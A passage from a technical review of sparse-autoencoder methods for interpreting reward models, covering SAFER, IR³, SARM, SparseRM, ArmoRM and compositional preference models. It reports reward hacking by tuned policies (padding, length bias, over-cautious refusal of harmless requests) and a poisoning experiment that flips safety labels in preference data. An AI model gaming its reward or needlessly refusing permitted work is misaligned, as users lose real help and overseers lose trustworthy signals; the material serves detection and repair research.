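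*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with simpler probes on many classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for the SAEs. An SAE may still be worth using to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. But a report claiming that SAE features predict preference should include the accuracy of a probe on the raw activity and of a simple classifier that uses only the text.

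### A known reward that the features did not reveal

The early work of Marks and colleagues is useful because the true reward was a short formula. They trained three small language models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive):

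reward = clip( (sum of the word scores) / 5, −10, +10 ).

The clip operation limits the reward to the range. "Great" has a score of 3.1 and "bad" has −2.5, so a text containing both and no other rated words gets 0.12. A text would need 17 uses of "great" to reach the upper limit. The average reward after training was around 2, so for most texts the rule was probably just a sum.

Marks and colleagues then looked for traces of this reward inside the trained policies. They trained SAEs on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most, and fitted a probe to predict a reward for each word from the SAE features. The probe's labels came from sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The label for "great" was the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the label for "awful" was its own distance from "okay", made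 negative.

The size of each label therefore came from the policy's activity, not from the reward, and the sign came from how the researchers had arranged the texts. A language model trained without a reward would also represent "awful" and "okay" differently, so the probe could predict these distances perfectly without finding anything the policy had learned from the reward.

The comparison with the actual VADER scores was a fairer test, and the results were poor. Marks and colleagues used Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.042 for Pythia-70m, 0.093 for Pythia-160m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m. If there are no ties, the probes put 51 to 55% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the Pythia-160m result was statistically significant.

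The probes did much better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative words correctly. These figures are hard to reconcile with the low rank correlations, because probes that get the sign right that often should also rank most positive words above most negative ones. The two measures may therefore come from different sets of words.

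On a simpler task, where the probe only had to classify the activity as positive or negative, its accuracy was at least 99.8%. Marks and colleagues had used DPO to make models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. But another language model had rewritten the examples to make them clearly good or bad, and a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the probe's inputs. Almost any classifier would do well on such data. Probing the same models before tuning would show how much of the accuracy depends on feedback.

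They also tried ablation. GPT-4 wrote labels for features and picked out those relevant to the task, and the researchers set these to zero and measured the average reward of 1,000 new continuations:

| Policy | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Removing the chosen features lowered the reward by 5% in one policy and 13% in another, and did not change it in the third. Removing an equal number of random features might also make a small model write worse, so without that comparison the drops are weak evidence that the chosen features mattered more than others.

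Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had reported a problem with the labels in an earlier forum post. To filter out accidents of training, they kept only features that appeared in two dictionaries of different sizes. In a version of the experiment that used a sentiment classifier as the reward, 21 of the 50 features they examined had labels about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the original model. All the texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could not distinguish a feature for negative opinions in general from one for negative opinions about films. They concluded that the data did not give a clear picture of the reward model.

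To recover the reward, the researchers needed to get the word scores right, apart from a common scale factor, show that the reward adds them together, and find the limits at ±10. The experiments did none of this. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not provide a mechanistic explanation" of what the policies learned from feedback.

### Testing features by changing the training data

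*SAFER* studies reward models directly. It trained two, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 102,000 preference pairs about safety. It ranked the SAE features by the score s and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. People gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of a random sample of 500 features. This supports the relevance ratings but doesn't test whether the features affect the reward.

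The signs of some features also seem to conflict with their labels. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, is more active in the chosen, safer responses, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. It may activate on any discussion of such themes, including refusals. Conversely, *SAFER* lists feature 11702 among the features of unsafe responses, although its label is about avoiding harm and promoting respect.

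For the main test, the researchers gave every preference pair a safety score. They added up the activity of the "safe" features in each response, subtracted that of the "unsafe" ones, divided by the number of tokens, and compared the two responses. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data and tested these on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. With 5% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's results were:

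| Pairs chosen for reversal | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| *SAFER* features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |

The features picked out pairs that mattered for safety and little else, and they worked much better than asking a language model. Results were broadly similar with other layers, dictionary sizes and numbers of features.

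Cleaning the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs helped less. Removing 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Reversing 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's safety score, by 0.9 points, so differences of a point or two may be partly noise.

The poisoning result is good evidence that these features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. It is weaker evidence about how the original reward model computes a score, because nobody altered a feature inside that model. The safety score also adds up all 32 features with equal weight. This was a convenient way to choose data, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model combines them the same way.

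### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A feature can separate high-reward from low-reward text for reasons that have little to do with its apparent meaning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts from a language model's reinforcement learning, and trained an SAE on the activity these texts produce in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, and 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and plotted them with UMAP, which places similar items close together.

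Much of this increase came from selecting features for separation and then measuring separation on the same texts. In a publicly available SAE trained on ordinary text, no features passed the selection threshold, and the 50 best gave a silhouette of only 0.02.

The texts also differed in ways visible without looking inside a network. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453, and all of them closed the reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward texts. Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers and measured the chance that each would rank a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one. This was 0.70 for a classifier that used only length, the closed section and the boxed answer, and 0.75 on new texts for one that used words and short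 phrases. They concluded that the features mostly reflected whether the model had produced a complete, well-formed answer.

That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The result for the three structural cues varied widely between subsets of the data (0.70 ± 0.20). Removing the words that mark answers and structure lowered the text classifier's cross-validation score only from 0.84 to 0.83, so the groups must also have differed in other ways. Comparing only complete answers of similar length would show whether anything related to reasoning quality remains.

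### What each kind of evidence licenses

If a feature is associated with preference, we can predict that responses with more of it will tend to win in similar data. The association does not show whether the reward model uses the feature itself or something that goes along with it, such as a boxed answer.

A label that passes its tests justifies a claim about when the feature is active, but not about how the feature affects the reward. A feature can have a large influence on the score even if nobody can describe it, and some perfectly labelled features can have none.

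An ablation comes closer, because it changes the network and measures the effect. Neither an association nor a contribution read through the reward head can replace it. Nadaf compared components' contributions in two reward models with the effects of replacing their activity, and found average rank correlations of only −0.256 and −0.027. A well-controlled ablation justifies the claim that removing this feature, in this way and on these inputs, changes the reward by a certain amount.

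The average effect of ablating a feature does not show how the reward model combines that feature with others. Ablating politeness has the same average effect under rewards A and B from the first section, so a researcher who reports only that average cannot tell whether the reward model gives points for politeness when the answer is wrong.

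## Writing the reward as a sum of feature contributions

The reward head takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the last internal state, and an SAE rewrites that state as a weighted sum of features. The score is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each active feature.

Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i (column i of the decoder D), and let e = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error. The vector is then

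h = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b + e,

and putting this into r = w · h + c gives

r = Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + (w · b + c) + w · e.

The number w · dᵢ is the feature's alignment with the reward head. It is the same for every response, and as Nadaf points out, a researcher can compute it without running the reward model. Multiplying it by the activation zᵢ gives the feature's contribution to the response's score. The second term is a constant, and the third is the part of the reconstruction error that affects the reward.

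For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

r⁺ − r⁻ = Σ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(w · dᵢ) + w · (e⁺ − e⁻).

### A worked pair

Suppose a dictionary has three features, with these alignments and activations:

| Feature | Alignment | Activation (chosen) | Activation (rejected) | Contribution (chosen) | Contribution (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a calculation | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
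| Apologises | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses bullet points | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The chosen response scores 1.4 higher than the rejected one. The apology feature accounts for 0.5 of that lead, but it is inactive in the chosen response, so a list of the features that raised that response's score would omit it. Bullet points raise both scores, but they raise the rejected response's score more.

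If the reward model's actual difference is 2.0, the features account for 1.4 of it and leave 0.6, or 30%, unexplained. The sum predicts that people will prefer the chosen response 80% of the time, while the model predicts 88%. For the same pair, the variance formula from earlier gives 1 − 0.6²/2² = 91% explained, rather than 70%, because it squares the error. A report should state which of these two measures it uses.

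Errors can also cancel. A researcher who dropped bullet points as a minor feature would get a difference of 1.7, which is closer to 2.0 than the full sum is. The result looks better only because one omission offsets another, so the remainder needs checking over many pairs. If it is close to zero on most pairs and large on a few, the dictionary has probably missed a rare feature, and reading those few pairs is a good way to find it.

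### Normalization and earlier layers

Most transformers normalize the final vector before the head acts on it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the standard form as

LN(h) = γ(h − μ)/s + β,

where μ is the mean of the vector's entries, s is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers for each entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean. Researchers can merge everything except the division by s into the neighbouring weights. The division is not linear, because s depends on the whole vector.

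The usual solution is to run the model, record s and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that this leaves the computed result unchanged, so the contributions to any one score still add up. But s varies between responses. An activation of 2 with an alignment of 0.8 contributes 1.6 when s = 1, but only 1.28 when s = 1.25.

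Treating s as constant also leaves out one way features can affect the reward. Suppose h = (3, 4), the normalization divides h by its length, and the head uses only the first number. The length is 5, so the reward is 3/5 = 0.6. A feature that points along the second number has an alignment of zero, so its contribution is zero when s is held constant. But removing it changes the vector to (3, 0), which has length 3, and raises the reward to 1. The feature had lowered the reward by 0.4 because it made the vector longer.

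Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this error in GPT-2 Small. They computed each attention head's contribution to a next-token score with s held constant, then compared it with the change in that score when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalization. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average change, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 to 66%. They then replaced every division by s with division by a fixed number, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the discrepancy fell to zero. The 49% figure could be quite different for SAE features in a reward model.

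A simple remedy is to train the SAE on the vector after the final normalization. The sum is then exact for every response, and the alignments stay the same across responses. Nadaf's library instead omits the normalization when computing the contributions but includes it when computing the reward. Nadaf calls this inconsistency small, but it means the contributions may not add up to the reward, even though Nadaf describes that equality as the library's cleanest correctness check.

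Using an SAE from an earlier layer causes a bigger problem. The final vector is the earlier vector plus everything that later layers add, so

r = w · (earlier vector) + w · (later additions) + c,

leaving normalization aside. The SAE splits up only the first term, but its features also influence the second. The formatting features that Sun and colleagues found in layers 1 to 3 probably act mostly through the later layers. Their direct contributions would miss most of that influence.

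A researcher can try to include the later layers by multiplying each activation by the slope of the reward with respect to it. This is accurate only if the later layers are close to linear. Suppose a later layer computes the product in reward B from the first section, C + CP. For a correct and polite answer, C = P = 1. The slope is 1 + P = 2 for correctness and C = 1 for politeness, so the contributions are 2 and 1. They add up to 3, but the reward is 2, because the method counts the product once for each feature. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding the later layers and attaching a new reward head to the SAE's activations.

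### Small reconstruction errors and large reward errors

SAE papers usually report how much of the variance in h the dictionary explains. That figure is a poor guide to w · e, the error in the reward. Suppose h has a total variance of 100, with 0.5 of it along w, and the SAE explains 99.5% of the total. If the unexplained 0.5 lies entirely along w, the features explain none of the variation in reward, but if it is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, they miss only 0.02%.

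Reward error and reconstruction error can be only loosely related. Sun and colleagues found reward errors of about a point in layers 0 to 9. These errors varied by less than a factor of two between layers, while the average squared reconstruction error varied about 70-fold.

A few very large activations can make the usual variance-explained figure even less informative. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a single direction holds 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. An SAE that reproduces this direction scores high on variance explained almost regardless of what else it captures. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

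The SAEs also rebuilt that direction from dozens of features whose other components cancelled out, and each training run used a different set. If this happens in a reward model, some of the largest contributions to the sum could cancel in pairs and be unrelated to the quality of the response. In GPT-2, penalizing the size of activations raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred between runs from 6% to 95%. The problem is probably milder for an SAE at the end of the network, where the dominant direction held much less of the variance in the one model tested.

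A better check is to put the reconstruction into the network and measure how the output changes. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses this to bound a language model's average prediction loss. The bound adds the loss with the reconstruction in place, the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and allowances for unfamiliar features and limited data. The paper also separates the error at the chosen layer from how much later layers amplify it. In Llama-3-8B, reconstructing a later layer produced a smaller error that was amplified less, but in GPT-2 Small the choice of layer mattered much less.

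The equivalent for a reward model is to replace the vectors of both responses and compare the new reward difference with the old one. If the vectors are replaced at the input to the reward head, the difference changes by exactly −w · (e⁺ − e⁻).

### IR³: recovering a reward from behaviour

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most complete use of this sum so far. They wanted to find out what a tuned language model had been rewarded for, using only its responses and those of the model it started from.

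Others had tried to recover such rewards. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) fitted a reward that separates non-toxic responses from toxic ones, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) included failures in the training objective. Both papers acknowledge that many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues call their version contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they take one response from the tuned policy and K from the starting model, and train a network R to pick out the tuned one:

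loss = −log( e^(R⁺) / (e^(R⁺) + Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ⁻)) ).

When K = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the tuned policy's response preferred. An ideal network would output log(π/π₀) plus some function of the prompt, which is DPO's implicit reward divided by β. But R is a separate network with its own linear reward head, so its feature contributions are much easier to write down. Beigi and colleagues used K = 4, about 50,000 comparisons and a network with 98 million parameters, and found that a network twice as large did no better.

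They then trained a TopK SAE on the vector just before R's reward head, with the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w · h − w · ĥ)².

The second term is the squared error in the reward, so it directly addresses the problem from the previous section. If w has length 1, an error along w adds 1 + λ times as much to the loss as an equally large error at right angles to w.

However, an SAE could satisfy the extra term with a feature that points along w and becomes more active as the score rises. The sum would then be accurate, but its main entry would mean only "this response gets a high reward". Checking how much of the sum comes from features almost parallel to w would reveal this.

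Beigi and colleagues call the resulting sum a scorecard. To find the entries responsible for reward hacking, where a policy exploits the reward without giving better answers, they collect perhaps 100 to 500 hacked responses and compute for each feature

index = (average contribution on hacked responses − average on ordinary ones) / (standard deviation on ordinary ones).

The rule selects features whose average contribution to the reward on hacked responses is positive and whose index is above 2. Suppose a helpfulness feature averages 1.5 on ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.7 on hacked ones. Its index is (1.7 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. If a padding feature averages 0.3 on ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.8 on hacked ones, its index is (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 2.5. The rule selects only the padding feature, even though the helpfulness feature contributes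 more to the reward.

This rule can miss common features. A feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength can pass the threshold only if it is on in fewer than 20% of ordinary responses. If it is on in half of them, its index cannot exceed 1, even if it is on in every hacked response. The rule also misses hacks that work by leaving something out. A policy might stop apologising to avoid a penalty, as in the worked pair, but the apology feature would never contribute positively.

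In responses with a length bias, the method selected 22 features. GPT-4o's labels for them fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an over-cautious policy, it selected 19 features related to refusals, hedging and appeals to safety.

### How close the recovered reward came

To test the recovered rewards, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to recover each one. They then trained new policies on the recovered rewards and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of the original tuned policies:

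| Original reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Win rate of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The introduction to *IR³* gives a rank correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but the paper's results range from 0.81 to 0.89. These are still good correlations for a method that uses no scores from the original reward model. The agreement on pairs is about the same as that between two training runs of one reward model in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, which used different pairs.

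Pairs of responses from the same policy are a stricter test than pairs that mix the tuned policy with the starting model. In one comparison, the tuned policy had an average true reward of 4.55 and the starting model 2.15, so a network that only recognised text from the tuned policy would order most mixed pairs correctly.

In the same comparison, a policy trained on the recovered reward reached 4.41, or 94% of the improvement. Its KL divergence from the tuned policy was 0.024, about half the starting model's 0.046. The new policy earned nearly as much reward as the tuned policy, but probably in a somewhat different way. DPO, trained on the same kind of contrast, did slightly better on both measures (4.52 and 0.018), but it does not produce a separate reward network to decompose.

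### Detecting and reducing reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues used the combined contribution of the selected features to detect hacked responses. They report AUROC, the chance that a random hacked response gets a higher detection score than a random ordinary one. It was 0.91 for an artificial case of over-optimised reward, 0.88 for length bias and 0.86 for excessive caution. The original reward alone scored 0.68 to 0.72. Simple rules designed for each setting scored 0.58 to 0.79, and length itself was the best of these rules for length bias.

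The comparison gives the scorecard an advantage, because Beigi and colleagues used labelled hacked responses to choose its features. A classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. The abstract reports a precision above 90%, but no results table gives precision at a chosen threshold. The closest figure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.78 to 0.84.

For the repair, they split the scorecard into a "clean" sum and a "hack" sum and trained the policy further in four ways. Method A maximises only the clean sum, method B also penalises the hack sum, and method C puts an upper limit on the hack sum. Method D samples 16 responses, picks the best one by the penalised score and trains on it if its hack sum is low enough. The columns below come from the three settings, with the last two both from the caution setting:

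| Training | Excess of original over true reward | Longer but worse responses | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 32% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Method A | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 0.45 | 15% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 0.71 | 24% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

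InfoRM, an earlier method and the strongest alternative in the comparison, reached 1.08 on the first measure and refused 14.5% of harmless requests. The policies improved, so the selected features are useful for changing behaviour. But the experiment had no control policy trained with the same number of randomly chosen features removed, so some of the gain could come from the additional training on a new reward.

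Beigi and colleagues also make the odd choice of putting the sum's constant in the hack part of the split, which affects two of the results. They use the absolute value of the hack part to detect hacking, so if the constant is −1, a response with 0.5 points from hacking features and one with 1.5 both get a detection score of 0.5. The constant also changes how strict the limit in method C is, although it doesn't depend on the response.

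### A substitute that may combine features differently

The features in the scorecard belong to R, the substitute network, and Beigi and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the exact reward used in training. They ask only that R explain the change in behaviour. That is enough for their repairs, which train on R's sum, but it does not establish how the original reward model combines its features.

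Suppose the original is reward B and both policies nearly always answer correctly. A substitute that computes C + P matches B on every correct answer. It differs from B only on polite, incorrect answers, where it gives a point for tone and B gives nothing. If such answers make up 2% of the data, the correlation between the two rewards will be high, and a policy trained on the substitute will look much like one trained on B until it gets questions it cannot answer.

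At least one of the five original models, ArmoRM, combines its parts differently from the scorecard. Nadaf describes it as computing 19 separate scores, such as helpfulness, and using a second network that sets their weights based on the prompt. The scorecard gives each feature a single fixed weight, so to match ArmoRM, the substitute would have to build the prompt's influence into the activations. This difference may explain why *IR³* recovered ArmoRM least well, but with only five models that could be a coincidence.

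### How much of the reward the scorecard recovers

*IR³* does not report how much of the reward the scorecard's sum recovers. The correlations in the fidelity table compare the original reward with the output of the whole substitute network, before the SAE replaces the network's last vector with features. The paper also omits the size of the dictionary, the number of active features and the reconstruction error. The loss includes a term for the reward error, but the paper does not report how small that term became.

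Without this figure, we can't tell how accurately the scorecard describes the original. Beigi and colleagues report an average linear correlation of 0.885 between the substitute and the originals. If the scorecard explained 90% of the variance in the substitute's output (a correlation of about 0.95), its correlation with the original reward could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on whether the two sets of errors add up or cancel. Measuring that correlation directly would take little extra work, because Beigi and colleagues had the original reward models.

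Nadaf doesn't provide the figure either. The library can compute every contribution. Nadaf proposes testing whether a few features recover most of the variation in reward, but had not yet done so.

A useful report would give the share of variance in reward differences on new pairs that all the features explain, and the share that the named features explain alone. The second figure matters more to a reader, who might see ten named features out of a hundred active ones. For a substitute like R, the report should also give both figures measured against the original reward model.

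### How each feature came to be active

A reward can be an exact sum of feature contributions even when it depends on an interaction between properties of the answer. The first section described two networks that compute reward B. In one, a neuron detects answers that are both correct and polite. An SAE at the last layer might find the features "correct" and "correct and polite", each with an alignment of 1. In the other network, it might find "correct" with an alignment of 2 and "correct and curt" with an alignment of −1. Both sums give a correct, polite answer exactly 2 points, with no remainder. B is not a plain sum of correctness and politeness, but it is a plain sum of these features because the earlier layers have already combined the two properties.

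When a single feature stands for "correct and polite", only its label can show the interaction. A language model that labels the feature from texts on which it is active will see many friendly answers and may well call it "polite". The contributions would still sum to the reward, but a reader would conclude that politeness always adds a point. To discover the mistake, someone would have to make a wrong answer polite and see that the feature stays inactive.

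## Building a reward model whose parts add up by design

Decomposing a finished reward model leaves an unexplained remainder. Developers can avoid this remainder by training a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of parts people can name. They still have to show that the parts match their names and that the model is accurate enough to use.

### SARM: a linear head on SAE features

Zhang and colleagues built the sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model (SARM) from Llama 3. They first trained a TopK SAE on the model's activations halfway through its layers, using about a billion tokens of web text. They kept only the activation vector at the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that describe the meaning of a passage rather than individual words.

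They then removed every layer above the SAE, connected the SAE's encoder to a new linear head, and trained the result on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. This training adjusted the head and the layers below the encoder, while the encoder stayed frozen. The reward is

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the final token of the response and wᵢ is its weight in the head.

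The head takes the activations directly, so SARM needs no decoder and its score includes no reconstruction error. If the encoder misses something about a response, that information cannot affect the reward.

GPT-4o labelled the features after training. Feature 58353, "calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.00080, and feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.00088. Zhang and colleagues describe ten features this way. They do not report what share of the reward differences those ten explain, and a single response can activate many more features.

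### How accurate SARM is

RewardBench 2 tests reward models in six categories. The version of SARM built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model whose developers also produced SARM's training data. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the SAE encoder with a randomly initialized linear layer of the same size:

| Category | SARM | Ordinary model | Random encoder |
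|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 60.1 | 64.5 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.2 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 71.7 | 64.9 |
| Average | 73.6 | 71.8 | 68.4 |

Most of SARM's lead comes from "Ties", which covers questions with several equally good answers. Without that category, the averages are 72.4 and 71.7. SARM also keeps only half of Llama's layers, so a fairer baseline would be a Llama cut at the same layer, with an ordinary head, trained on the same pairs. In a smaller SARM, changing the dictionary size or the number of active features moved the average between 62.0 and 63.9, so the 1.8-point lead could come partly from the choice of settings. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a linear head on sparse features must greatly reduce accuracy.

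The drop to 68.4 shows that pretraining the encoder helps. An SAE pretrained on every token, not just sentence endings, reached 71.5. But a pretrained encoder starts with information from a billion tokens of text, while a randomly initialized layer has to learn everything from 80,000 pairs. Pretraining could therefore improve accuracy even if nobody could interpret the encoder's features.

### Editing one safety feature

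Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by hand. They picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses, using the score from *SAFER*, and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else in RewardBench 2.

Part of this result is arithmetic, since multiplying wᵢ by a constant m changes the reward by exactly (m − 1)wᵢzᵢ, whatever the feature means. The experiment does suggest that the feature is active mostly in safe responses to safety prompts.

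Even that evidence is incomplete, because "everything else" combined the rejected responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts. If rejected safety responses made up a tenth of this group and each gained a full point, the group's average would rise by only 0.1. The edit would then have raised the scores of safe and unsafe responses without widening the gap between them. Plotting the rejected safety responses separately would show whether this happened.

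### Whether the features keep their meaning

Freezing the encoder fixes its weights, but a feature's activation also depends on the vectors that reach the encoder, and reward training changes the layers that produce those vectors. Suppose a feature with a positive weight in the reward at first activates on advice about privacy. Training can lower the loss by changing those layers so that the feature also activates on other good responses. The feature could come to mean "good response", even though the feature contributions would still add up exactly to the reward.

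GPT-4o wrote the feature labels after reward training, so they describe the finished model, but some are imprecise. The example texts for "ethical considerations" include a closing offer to answer more questions, and one sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". GPT-4o also described each feature and graded its consistency in the same reply. These labels need the tests on new text described earlier. Comparing the texts that activate each feature before and after reward training would show how much its meaning changed.

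Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training does not guarantee features that match human concepts. The layers below the encoder may also have already combined several properties into one feature, as with the two networks that compute reward B.

### SparseRM: selected directions and a small network

*SparseRM* leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network. It selects 128 SAE features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. It then takes the dot product of the language model's vector with each feature's decoder direction and feeds the 256 results into the small network, which has a hidden layer of 512 units.

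This reward is not a sum of feature contributions, because the hidden layer can combine its inputs nonlinearly. The inputs, which are dot products with feature directions, also differ from the SAE's activations. If one feature is active at strength 5 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a second feature's direction, the first adds 1 to the second's dot product, even when the second is inactive. A label written for a feature's activations may therefore not fit the number that SparseRM uses.

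With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, the accuracy on three sets of preference pairs was:

| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Using only the selected directions is almost as accurate as using the whole vector, and policies trained on data filtered by SparseRM did slightly better than those trained on data filtered by the whole-vector version. But random directions come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on having found meaningful features.

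### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

SARM uses the same weights for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, call fixed weights "too rigid", since safety should count for a lot in prompts that invite dangerous answers and for little in requests for help with mathematics. Their model, ArmoRM, uses an existing Llama-3 reward model, kept frozen. A linear layer fitted to rating data from eight datasets produces 19 scores, including correctness and verbosity. A gating network computes the weight for each score from the model's vector at the end of the prompt. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

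Most of the scores rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to make its correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. The reward is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity),

where gᵢ(x) is the weight of score i for prompt x. The correction makes the weights misleading if read alone. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness 0.6 and correctness 0.4, with λ values of 0.5 and 0.2. Verbosity has a gate weight of zero, but an extra point of it lowers the reward by 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.38 if the other two scores stay the same.

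ArmoRM's gate sets the weights using only the prompt, so for a fixed prompt the reward is a sum of the scores with constant weights. The weights can change between prompts, which lets ArmoRM make correctness count for more in medical questions than elsewhere. But it cannot reproduce reward B from separate scores for correctness and politeness, because in reward B the weight of politeness depends on whether the answer is correct. It could do so only if one of the 19 scores already combined the two.

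ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, up from 83.6 for the model it was built from. Its score rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on difficult chat comparisons and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning. The comparison has no version with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the extra data rather than the gate. The gate is a network with three hidden layers, and the weights it assigns to a prompt come with no explanation. The 19 scores are read from an otherwise ordinary network, and patching experiments are needed to test how well such scores predict the effect of changing that network.

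### Concepts scored by a language model

Developers can also choose the parts before training and have a language model score them. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5 to rate each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability. They added the response's length, put all the scores on a common scale, and used logistic regression on the score differences to find one weight per feature.

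One of their examples asks what you can create with the programming language Java. One answer mentions applications that run on a computer, and the other is just "Robots". The three largest weights in the GPT-3.5 version give:

| Feature | Weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.700 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.988 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 2.259 | 0.42 |

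Together, the three favour the first answer by 0.83, a 70% preference. Factuality contributes the most, despite having the smallest weight.

The feature names still need checking. In the Flan-T5 version, the largest weight, +0.420, belongs to a feature called "fail to consider context". A positive weight on a failure makes sense only if the scale is reversed or the feature measures something other than its name. "Helpfulness" is a separate concern because, on a dataset about helpfulness, scoring it is close to asking which response people prefer.

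Go and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses and used Claude 2 to compare its choice with a random one. On one dataset, the picks of a standard reward model won 59% of the time, those of the Flan-T5 version 74%, and those of the GPT-3.5 version 81%. On the other dataset, the figures were 56%, 58% and 67%. Two compositional models trained on separate halves of the data agreed with each other more closely than two standard models did, presumably because each had only 14 weights to fit.

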